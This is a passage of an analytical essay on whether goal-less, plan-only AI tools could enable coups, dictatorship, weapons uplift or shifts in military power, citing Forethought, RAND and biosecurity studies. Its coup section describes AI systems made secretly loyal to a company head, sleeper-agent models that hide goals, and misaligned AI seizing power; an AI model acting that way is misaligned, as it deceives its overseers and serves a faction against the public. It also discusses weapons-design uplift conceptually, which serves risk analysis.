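He also said that a small group using AI to build a dictatorship, eventually a worldwide one, is probably more likely than a loss of control over AI. The group could watch the population, shape public opinion, find and kill its opponents, and develop weapons able to destroy countries that disagreed with it. He expects such a dictatorship to be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century, which had no comparable technology.

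Much of this requires only information. A program that reads messages and estimates how likely each writer is to oppose the government outputs only probabilities, and police officers still have to make the arrests. Similarly, a tool can write propaganda for people to broadcast. A ruler who wanted machines to make the arrests as well would need more than a plan-only tool.

Bengio's ranking of the two dangers partly reflects his confidence in Scientist AI, since he explained it by saying that he now sees a way to avoid unintended loss of control. The ranking is therefore not strong evidence that dictatorship is likely, and someone who expects Scientist AI to fail has less reason to accept the ranking. But his statement that "technical safety is not sufficient" doesn't depend on the ranking, because even a perfect technical solution wouldn't settle who controls the system.

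He suggested a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily. A government could break the last of these promises with a tool that only produces plans and works as intended.

Bengio thinks these matters get too little attention. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, he gave the examples of companies that might use AI to create or preserve monopolies and politicians who might use it to strengthen their hold on power against their opponents.

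### Four kinds of user

The people who might misuse a plan-only tool differ in what they want, what they already have and how much they need to hide.

| User | Typical motive | Resources besides the tool | Need for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | Revenge, ideology or notoriety | Few: little money, no staff, perhaps no workshop | Very high: discovery usually ends the attempt |
| Company | Profit and market share | Staff, capital, factories, lawyers | Moderate: protects trade secrets but mostly operates openly |
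| State | Security, conquest or control of its population | Armed forces, laboratories, tax revenue, legal authority | Variable: can classify its work but must hide it from foreign intelligence |
| Insider at the developer | Personal or political power | Early access to the best systems, large amounts of computing power | High: must avoid colleagues, directors and the government |

A lone attacker gains the most from not having to consult anyone. Every chemist or engineer he approaches might report him, while a tool on his own computer won't unless someone has designed it to. But he also has the fewest resources for carrying out a plan. Even if he succeeds, he is more likely to destroy something than to gain power. His attack would pose strategic risk mainly if it weakened one country so much that others could take advantage.

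The categories can overlap. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes an imaginary group of hackers, backed by a rogue state, who attack an enemy country's financial system. The damage spreads to healthcare, commerce and defence, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money. The state gives the hackers resources they would otherwise lack, and working through them makes it easier for the state to deny involvement.

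A company might pose a strategic risk without secrecy or criminal intent. Martin imagines a dominant firm, AdvanTech, that uses its early lead in AI to squeeze out competitors, fight off regulation and shape public opinion. A plan-only tool could supply much of what AdvanTech needs, including pricing plans, lobbying strategies and advertisements, and the firm's employees could put them to use. This would make the firm unassailable only if its competitors couldn't buy equally good advice.

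States fit the premise most easily. They have armies and factories, they routinely compete with one another, and their citizens often regard the competition as legitimate. Bengio and colleagues cite military supremacy as a reason governments want advanced AI. A state can also follow a plan for years even if some of the officials involved don't know its purpose.

Martin's rough ratings agree with this emphasis on states. He rates AI-related war as moderately plausible and highly severe, and calls it the biggest threat. He rates expansionist totalitarianism as having low plausibility and moderate to high severity. He thinks the gradual decay of society, a category that includes terrorism and AdvanTech, is more plausible but generally less severe. He says the ratings come from initial intuition. They also cover far more than plan-only tools, since his war scenario includes drone swarms. The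 2019 survey of researchers that prompted his work is hardly more reliable, because the respondents' median confidence in their own estimates was 2 out of 7.

### Insiders and coups

Insiders at an AI developer can use the best systems before anyone else, and some may be able to use them without the usual safeguards. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials could use such access to seize power, even in established democracies.

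One argument is that sufficiently advanced AI would weaken a check on dictators, who depend on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay and workers can strike. The check would weaken if leaders could replace these people with machines that obey only the leaders. For example, an army might buy robot soldiers that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone deciding which takes priority. In some situations the robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused.

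Another danger is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy systems that would help him take over. Forethought points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

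Neither danger applies to a plan-only tool as such. Robot soldiers do much more than output information, and a secretly loyal system has a goal, even though a person gave it that goal. An insider could still tamper with a plan-only tool so that it gave his opponents slightly worse advice, but the tool would then favour one side, which is the kind of preference that Bengio and colleagues want to exclude.

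The remaining danger is that a few people might keep for themselves AI systems that surpass human experts in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The report includes an estimate that, if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain in their use of computation, a leading project might be able to run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. A plan-only version of this workforce could design and advise but couldn't build or fight.

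Some uses of exclusive access still require machines to replace people. In one of the report's scenarios, a small group secretly develops autonomous weapons without any human workers who might expose the project. With a plan-only tool, the group would still need a factory and people to run it, any of whom could expose the project.

Other uses require only advice. A tool could suggest political strategies, write propaganda and find weaknesses in a country's constitution. A president who wanted to weaken the courts by legal means might need little else, because he already has ministers, lawyers and a party. This kind of gradual takeover seems the most plausible way for advice alone to enable a coup. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a military coup, provided the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Good advice could help plotters predict which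 units would stay out, but they would still need battalions willing to follow them.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs twenty officers, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports it is about 36%. If a tool helps the leader choose more reliable officers, so that each has only a 2% chance of reporting it, that figure rises to about 67%. This is a large increase, but the leader still faces about a one-in-three chance of exposure. If robots replace all twenty officers, this source of exposure disappears.

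Forethought's report warns that after a coup, a new ruler could replace even his closest supporters with AI systems and stay in power indefinitely. A ruler with a tool that only produced plans and data would still depend on guards, tax collectors and engineers, who could turn against him. The tool might help him seize power, but the report's reasons for thinking he could keep it indefinitely rely mostly on AI replacing people.

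A plotter might prefer a tool without goals. In *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader argues that people attempting such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI systems to take power themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems and couldn't easily use other people to control them. A tool without goals would greatly reduce that danger for the plotter and everyone else.

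A research tool with no goals of its own would also have no objection to helping with a coup. Forethought recommends rules that prevent AI systems from giving such help, and security strong enough to keep even senior executives from using versions without guardrails. An executive who obtained such a version of the tool would get whatever advice he asked for. Forethought also wants developers to share their best capabilities with several independent groups. This would deny the executive the exclusive advantage he could gain if access were restricted to a trusted few.

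## When a design or dataset is the missing ingredient

The third premise is that a plan-only tool can supply what ambitious people lack. The value of a design or dataset, like that of the propeller drawing, depends on what else its user has, and simple arithmetic shows how strongly.

### Multiplying the stages

A project to make and use a physical object has roughly four stages: design, materials, production and use. It fails if any one of them fails. Suppose an armed group wants a new long-range drone. It has a 5% chance of coming up with a design that works, a 50% chance of getting the materials, a 20% chance of building the drone properly and a 50% chance of using it as planned. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the four:

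0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0025

That is one chance in 400. If a plan-only tool raises the chance of a working design to 90%, the product becomes

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.045

or about one chance in 22. The uplift is 18-fold.

A group with a talented designer and a terrible workshop might have a 90% chance of a working design but only a 1% chance of building the drone properly. With the same odds for materials and use, its overall chance of success is 0.00225, or one in 444. A tool that guaranteed a perfect design would raise this to 0.0025, an improvement of 11%.

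The two groups start with almost the same chance of success, but the tool greatly improves one group's chance and barely changes the other's. Predicting a tool's uplift therefore requires knowing which stage is holding the user back.

Even a perfect design could not raise the chance of success above 5% for the group without a designer, because the probabilities of success at its other three stages multiply to 0.05. After an 18-fold uplift, it would still fail more than 95% of the time. But if a hundred such groups tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.25 to 4.5, a serious change for anyone who has to defend against all of them.

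The multiplication assumes that the stages are independent, but they often aren't. A design that uses common materials and ordinary machine tools makes the later stages easier, while a brilliant design that needs a rare alloy makes them harder. Teams that are good at one stage also tend to be good at others, so a team that can design a good drone is more likely than most to be able to build one. A tool would weaken this link by giving good designs to teams that couldn't have produced them. Anyone who estimated such a team's chances of building a design from the record of earlier teams with good designs would probably overestimate the danger.

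A tool may also help after the design stage. A dataset of predicted alloy strengths helps with choosing materials, and a weather forecast helps with using the finished product. If the tool also gave the armed group instructions for fixing its manufacturing faults, and this raised its chance of building the drone from 20% to 40%, the overall chance would be 9% and the uplift 36-fold.

If the group had enough money and time for five independent attempts at production, each with a 20% chance of success, its chance of succeeding at that stage would be about 67%, and its overall chance with the tool's design would be about 15%. States can usually afford more attempts than lone attackers, so a good design helps them more.

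*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes misuse as a chain in which someone combines an AI capability with other capabilities before any harm occurs. In its example, the ability to design new toxins is a problem only if someone can also produce and distribute them. The paper notes that controls on chemical weapons focus far more on materials than on information.

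### Weapons whose design was not the main obstacle

The probabilities above are invented, but a Cold War experiment gives some idea of how the stages compare for a nuclear weapon. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design one using only unclassified sources. A third joined the following year, and one of the original pair later left. Documents from this Nth Country Experiment, collected by the National Security Archive (2025), show that Livermore was interested in something close to strategic risk. The weapon had to have a "militarily significant" yield, and a few such weapons had to give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations".

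The physicists finished their design after about three person-years of work, and the experiment ended in 1967. They thought the design was credible without a test. One of them later recalled a senior Livermore scientist telling him that the bomb would have made an explosion "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

It is less clear whether the physicists' design would have worked. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, noted that censors had removed nearly everything relevant to that question from the official report. The surviving fragments of an internal critique suggest that the physicists were too confident about the yield. Wellerstein thought confidence in yield calculations was the hardest thing for a newcomer to acquire, since the United States and the Soviet Union had calibrated theirs with a great many test explosions.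 He concluded that the recollection about Hiroshima was the only evidence of success.

There is now somewhat more evidence that the design would have worked. In the Archive's collection, a State Department notice calls the design workable, and a briefing records the scientist who edited the official report giving the experiment's success as one of two facts about it that were not secret. This makes success more likely but doesn't settle the matter, because these are short statements by officials, one of whom worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and nobody ever built the device.

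But even a perfect design would have left most of the work undone. An appendix to the official report lists plutonium production as the main expense, with a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million in the money of the time and around $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. Running those plants for one year would have taken roughly a hundred times as much labour as the design did. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Michael Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including fissile material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site and institutions able to manage large construction projects.

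A government that can assemble all of this can also find three good physicists, so it is in much the same position as the group with the talented designer. A plan-only tool would save it some time at the stage where it needs the least help. Livermore's editor doubted that any three physicists could have done the job, because the three who did it were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. A group with no physicists would therefore get far more help from a tool, but it would be very unlikely to have a reactor.

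A more recent demonstration concerns chemical weapons. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses software to propose molecules that might become drugs. The software normally scores a molecule higher if it is likely to have a useful biological effect and lower if it is likely to be toxic. While preparing a talk on misuse for a conference on chemical and biological threats, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the software then generated 40,000 molecules within hours. They included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic.

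This is a clear example of people supplying the goal. The software had no preference for poison over medicine, and its owners redirected it with a small change, using an ordinary computer that was several years old.

The demonstration is much weaker evidence that such a list gives anyone a weapon. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company made none of the molecules and decided not to narrow down the list even by computer. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, treats the result as proof that the software is easy to redirect, but not that the new molecules are toxic. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, objected that past weapons programmes have repeatedly found that what looks possible in theory doesn't work in practice.

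The presence of known chemical weapons on the list also suggests that someone who wants a chemical weapon isn't short of designs. If the old designs already work, 40,000 more won't help him obtain ingredients or avoid poisoning himself. New molecules could still matter if they got around controls written for the old ones. That would make materials easier to obtain, and a careful estimate of uplift would have to count it at that stage.

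### Finding out which designs work

A list of candidates becomes a design only once somebody finds out which of them work. Nobody did this for the 40,000 molecules. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute did it for something much safer, viruses that infect bacteria.

Such viruses, or phages, could one day replace antibiotics that have stopped working. The researchers used Evo, a family of models that learn the patterns in DNA much as a language model learns the patterns in text. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported the result before the work had been peer reviewed, and quoted the computational biologist Brian Hie as saying that no AI system had generated an entire genome before. A genome is harder to design than a single protein because its genes and proteins have to work together.

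Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) describes how a model generated thousands of genomes using a small, well-studied phage as a template. A graduate student, Samuel King, worked out what traits a promising genome should have and wrote software to pick the best candidates. The team had nearly 300 of them made and tested them on bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages worked well. A few did better than the natural phage, and a mixture of the 16 quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage.

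The 16 phages also differed from the template. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues confirmed by electron microscopy that one of them uses a packaging protein from a distant branch of the evolutionary tree. So AI-generated designs can be both new and functional, which the list of molecules could not show.

About one tested genome in nineteen made it onto the final list. That success rate is excellent for a laboratory that can test 300 genomes, but poor for somebody who can test only one. If each design independently had a 5% chance of working, a user who tested 14 would have about an even chance of finding one that worked, and a user who tested 60 would have about a 95% chance. The tool's uplift at the design stage therefore depends partly on the user's laboratory and favours organisations that already have good ones, which is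 another way in which the stages aren't independent.

Hie argues that existing pathogens are a greater danger than AI-designed ones because they are easier to obtain and produce. As with known chemical weapons, this is a good argument about an attacker who would be satisfied with an existing disease, but it is less reassuring about a state that wants a weapon its rivals have not prepared for. Still, the step from phages to such a weapon is long. The phage template has fewer than 6,000 letters of DNA, and its natural form is easy to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, finds no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and then showed that it worked. It also concludes that the barriers between design and production are falling.

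### Skill that nobody wrote down

People can have a correct design and still fail because they lack the skill to carry it out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used historical records and interviews with weapons designers to argue that tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, is crucial to making nuclear weapons. They concluded that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in an important but qualified sense, even if every blueprint were still on file. A country that wanted them back would have to reinvent part of the craft.

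Their best-known evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. They wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. Twenty years later, Livermore also took unwritten knowledge seriously. It made the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors couldn't give anything away through their facial expressions.

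How far this argument applies to an AI tool depends on why the knowledge is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition, which covers knowledge that people have not put into words and "perhaps cannot" put into words. For example, a machinist may know from the sound of a cutting tool that it is about to break. If she has never told anyone what to listen for, an AI system might work it out from recordings and explain it to an apprentice. If the sound can't be described, the apprentice will have to learn it by using the machine and breaking a few cutters.

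Some evidence suggests that language models can help with knowledge that people have merely failed to write down. In tests for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems that people normally learn about only from colleagues or by trying a procedure themselves. Every model scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that models were at or near expert level at spotting errors planted in written laboratory instructions. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models can infer unstated rules from experts' decisions and turn them into steps for novices to follow.

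All of this weakens the tacit-knowledge argument, but perhaps less than one might infer from the scores. To write a multiple-choice question about a piece of knowledge, someone must already have put it into words. The question also describes the problem correctly, which a novice with a failed experiment may be unable to do. And inferring rules from experts' decisions requires a record of those decisions, which weapons laboratories don't publish.

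### Novices at a screen and at a bench

Two experiments published in February 2026 used models of roughly the same generation and got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems that could be solved entirely on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the problem sets had scores from experts working without models, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better still on their own, so the novices' involvement apparently lowered accuracy.

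In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in a real laboratory. The participants worked there for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. All participants received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but no biology teaching. They had to choose their own methods and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

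Together, the tasks resembled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show much about whether language models help. The data are consistent with the models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters, and also with their raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, at rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with language models. They later calculated that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

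Other results suggest a modest benefit. About 69% of participants with language models grew the cells, compared with 55% of those without, and they did so around six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the data from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, and the range includes no effect.

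If a tool made three independent stages each 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would become about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated a factor of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together. Both figures are too uncertain for the gap to mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that small gains at each stage will multiply across the sequence.

The trial also provides mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. Experts the researchers consulted expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices without language models learned it. Assembling DNA was the greater problem, partly because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. That fits the idea that some skills are easier to show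 than to describe, but a plan-only tool could in principle produce videos as well as text.

The trial measured part of the production stage in the stage model. Participants already had a laboratory, equipment and ingredients, and they knew what they had to make. They didn't have to raise money, buy anything or hide, and because the tasks were separate, they didn't have to carry a project through from beginning to end. Real attackers would find all of this harder, but they could take longer than eight weeks, and some would start with more skill.

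The other reason for caution is the age of the models, most of which were available by June 2025 and were more than a year old by October 2026. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make far fewer errors in the kind of sequence analysis that held the participants back. They also advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence that success on computer-based tasks did not fully carry over to lab work in mid-2025, but it is poor evidence of how large the gap is now.

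### Who connects the stages

So far a person has carried the tool's output from one stage to the next. Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses machines that do this themselves. King led the work on Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised its conclusions. In his terms, an assistant helps with part of the research under close human direction, while an AI Scientist does the whole cycle with some autonomy. A model that only makes predictions doesn't qualify as an AI Scientist, however valuable its predictions are.

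King thinks that machines can already automate the individual parts of science and that the remaining problem is to integrate them. He also sees a danger in that integration, because AI Scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions" with no person in between.

This argument has a lot of merit. An agent that could look up the science, plan the work, order the materials and run the equipment would raise the odds of success at every stage. It would also remove the need for staff who might make mistakes or expose the project, while a plan-only tool would still require them. On this view, the main concern is the connection between the stages, and a tool that only produces designs is a fairly minor part of the problem.

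A person can connect a plan-only tool to equipment that carries out its plans. If a laboratory's robots accept instructions as a file and the tool can write that file, the user only has to press a button, even though the tool itself takes no action. The same would be true of a commercial laboratory that accepted orders over the internet, unless it screened them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes protein-engineering systems that already design, build and test in a nearly continuous loop. As such equipment spreads, production will get easier for people who have never worked in a laboratory, and an unchanged tool will give them more uplift.

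King's distinction therefore matters most where production still takes many skilled people. His warning that AI Scientists could concentrate scientific power still applies, because an organisation with plenty of laboratories and staff could gain some of that power from a tool that only gave it better ideas than its rivals had.

### Outputs that need no factory

Some outputs have hardly any production stage. A computer program is finished when the tool has written it. The only materials needed are a computer and electricity, and making a million copies takes seconds.

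Suppose the armed group pursues a software project with the same 5% chance of a working design and 50% chance of successful use, but with materials and production set to 1. Its chance of success is 2.5% without the tool and 45% with a tool that raises the chance of a working design to 90%. The uplift is 18-fold, as it was for the drone project, but the drone project's chance of success rose only from 0.25% to 4.5%. Comparing tools by uplift alone would miss this difference.

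Software is also quick to test. A user can run a program, see where it fails and ask the tool for a correction a minute later, whereas the Stanford team had to have each genome made before testing it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect that AI will make new ideas almost free while physical tests stay expensive, so ideas will have to wait for laboratory testing. A promising new drug, for example, may still need a decade of clinical trials. They think fields where a computer can check answers may advance much faster than the rest.

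Simulation can replace some physical testing. Our engineer can test a thousand propellers on a computer before she makes one, and a more accurate simulator would let her make fewer. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that simulations are often crude, and that automated systems are good at finding solutions that exploit the simulations' flaws. For example, a propeller that performs well only because the simulator ignores vibration can break apart on its first flight.

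Text, pictures and many datasets can be used immediately, as code can. The ministry with the protest forecasts could act on them the same afternoon. But these outputs still have to get through the use stage. Anderljung and Hazell note that a propagandist with unlimited text needs social-media accounts that look genuine, and that platforms can make such accounts harder to get. Sabotage software such as Stuxnet is useless without a way into the right machine.

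The use stage is also where other people can respond. Armed forces value tools that find software flaws as a means of attack, but these tools work just as well for the software's owner. If the owner finds and repairs a flaw first, an attack that relies on it will fail, however good the attacker's program is.

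## How plans and data could shift military power

A new weapon poses strategic risk only if its owner can use it before rivals match it or find a way around it. The fourth premise is that people could gain such an advantage from the outputs of a tool that only produces plans and data. How plausible this is depends partly on how large the advantage has to be.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The largest gain discussed in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), readers applied the idea to two historical cases.

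In the sixteenth century, a few hundred Spaniards overthrew the Aztec empire, and a similar force overthrew the Inca empire. One reader took this as proof that a small group with better technology can defeat millions. Others replied that the Spaniards also benefited from hostages, epidemics and many local allies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought the allies made the case more relevant to AI, because an AI system might also win by advising one side on strategy in a human war. He was imagining an AI that ends up in charge, but an adviser with no goals of its own could help its side just as much.

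The other case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities at once and kept replenishing its small stock of bombs. Another reader doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Nobody can settle the question, but the standard is so demanding that even sole possession of the atomic bomb may not have met it. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, any small group within it would have struggled to do so.

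Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a project with a budget of a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's armed forces even if it became 1,000 times as productive. He thought a decisive advantage would most likely require a rapid jump in capability that took the rest of the world by surprise.

Bostrom, who thought that an oracle might give its operator such an advantage, also compared oracles with "genies", AI systems that carry out a command and then wait for another. As summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, he argues that people who plan to confine a genie tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask for blueprints instead of actions. That is sensible protection against the machine, but a government with factories could build what the blueprints describe, and its neighbours would be protected only until it finished.

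Strategic risk requires much less than world domination, since a change in the balance between two neighbours is enough.

### Wonder weapons and wider shifts

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research organisation, published a paper in February 2025 on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might affect national security. They define AGI as AI with at least human-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre (2025) summarised the paper for a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*.

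One of the five problems is that an AGI might become an independent actor beyond human control. Only this problem clearly requires the machine to have goals. Another is that an AGI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, the kind of uplift discussed in the previous section. The other three directly concern the balance of power between states.

A "wonder weapon" is a capability that gives the first country to have it a sudden, decisive lead. Mitre's example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's cyberdefences that its owner could launch a first cyberattack that leaves the enemy completely unable to respond with one of its own.

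A "systemic shift" is broader and usually slower. For example, AI might favour forces that find things over forces that hide, or a few precise weapons over many crude ones. Mitre argues that military innovation has historically favoured countries that adopt a technology well over those that invent it. In a paper on international security, OpenAI similarly observes that economic strength and general-purpose technologies have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons have. RAND (2026) likewise treats the race to develop AGI and the race to gain military power from AI as separate.

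This makes a country less likely to dominate others merely because it built the best plan-only tool. But it also means that equal access to the tool would not guarantee equal military power, because a country with better factories, officers and procurement would get more out of the same answers.

The remaining problem is instability. States might start a war or an arms race because of what they think a rival's AI can do, whether or not they are right.

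### How long a lead lasts

An example with invented numbers shows how a plan could create a lead. Suppose a state uses a plan-only tool to design a drone that existing air defences can't stop, and fields the drone after 24 months. A rival learns of the project at month 6 and needs another 24 months to field its own version, so it catches up at month 30, 6 months after the first state fielded its drone.

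Now suppose the tool also produces better production plans, which cut the state's time from 24 months to 9. The rival still catches up at month 30, so the state's lead grows from 6 months to 21. The drone is no better than before, but the state can build more of them before the rival catches up. If its factories make 50 drones a month, it would have about 1,050 by then, rather than about 300.

Saving 15 months is a lot to expect from a plan, however. Suppose the original 24 months consisted of 4 for design, 8 for building a factory, 6 for testing and 6 for training crews. A tool that made design instantaneous would save only 4 months and extend the lead to 10 months. To finish in 9 months, the state would also have to cut the other 20 by more than half. A good plan might help by reusing an old factory or combining several tests, but crews still need flight time and concrete needs time to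 set. A country with idle factories and experienced crews could save far more time than one starting from nothing.

The rival can also respond in several ways:

- **Use a similar tool.** If the rival also needs only 9 months, it catches up at month 15 and the lead falls back to 6 months. When both sides are equally fast, the lead is just the time that the rival takes to find out.
- **Develop a countermeasure.** If the rival can adapt its air defences in 10 months, it is ready at month 16. In the slow case, this is 8 months before the first drone enters service. In the fast case, the state has 7 months in which the drone still works as intended.
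- **Steal the plans.** A stolen design would save the rival its 4 months of design work. Stolen production plans could save it much more.

Speed also makes a project easier to keep secret, because spies have less time to discover it. If the rival had no similar tool and learned of the fast project only when the drones appeared at month 9, the lead would be the full 24 months. The most worrying case is a state that has the tool to itself, builds quickly and hides the project well. Each of these conditions is plausible, but the lead shrinks considerably if any one of them is not met.

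Martin classifies accelerated weapons research as an intermediate-term risk and cyberattacks as a near-term one, partly because cyberattacks depend mainly on software. This fits the example, since a software weapon would skip most of the 20 months that are hardest for the tool to shorten.

### Why armies may adopt AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that sudden shifts are unlikely. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting them. Methods can improve quickly, but people and organisations take time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

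Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so applying it to armies takes some care. Armies have many of the features that slow adoption, such as long procurement processes and equipment that stays in service for decades. But they can change quickly in wartime, and their commanders can order people to use a new system.

The American military's experience with Maven supports both sides. Adoption was fairly gradual. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that more than 20,000 military personnel were using the resulting platform, the Maven Smart System, by May 2025. But once the platform was in place, improvements to it could have large effects. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) reports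 that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

A tool that only produces plans and data might follow the same pattern. An army would need years to turn an unfamiliar drone design into a working force, but it could use better target data almost immediately if its officers already worked with such data. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for new hardware than for information that fits into an existing system.

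### Knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses

Knowing where an opponent is weak may shift military power without any new weapon. Some nuclear powers rely on submarines to survive a surprise attack, because an enemy can't destroy submarines it can't find. If a plan-only tool could infer their positions from ocean data, its owner could threaten the submarines with weapons it already had. This is an example of the contest between hiders and finders that Mitre describes.

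Such a tool would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the opponent has ten submarines at sea and the tool has a 90% chance of locating each one, independently of the others. The chance of locating all ten is about 35%, and one surviving submarine could still destroy several cities. If the tool had a 99% chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all ten would be about 90%. A government might still refuse to accept a 10% risk of nuclear retaliation. But the opponent might not want to rely on that restraint, and could disperse its forces or put them on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely.

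Software flaws are another kind of weakness. Mitre's cyber strike would require the attacker to know about a great many of them and to disable every system the enemy could use to launch a cyberattack in return. Even then, the enemy would keep its missiles and aircraft unless these depended on the same systems.

Most of the AI systems that people test for this ability are agents. Those that the UK's AI Security Institute evaluates, for example, can run commands, look at the results and try again, and in some tests they attack simulated networks. Their success rates are a poor guide to what a plan-only tool could do. Their findings do carry over, because a skilled team could exploit a flaw in the same way whether an agent or a plan-only tool described it.

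A plan-only tool would have to find flaws by reading code, or by proposing tests for its users to run and report on. This would be slower than running the tests itself, unless the users automated the exchange with scaffolding. But a state preparing for a possible war may have months to search, so the tool could still give it a long list of flaws.

The defender can search for flaws too. Suppose a military network has 100 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find 60. If their findings are independent, the defender will have missed about 24 of the attacker's 60. If both use the same tool, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so the defender will have missed fewer of the attacker's. The defender can also give the tool complete source code and network plans, which the attacker may not have.

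These advantages depend on repairing the flaws in time. If the defender in the independent case had repaired only half of the flaws it found, the attacker would have been left with 42 instead of 24. Armed forces often struggle to make repairs because they can't easily take a ship or a radar station out of service, and the original supplier may no longer exist. Defenders therefore gain most if they get the tool early and can update their equipment quickly. An attacker that has the tool to itself for a year could gain a considerable advantage, even if the tool would eventually make everyone's software safer.

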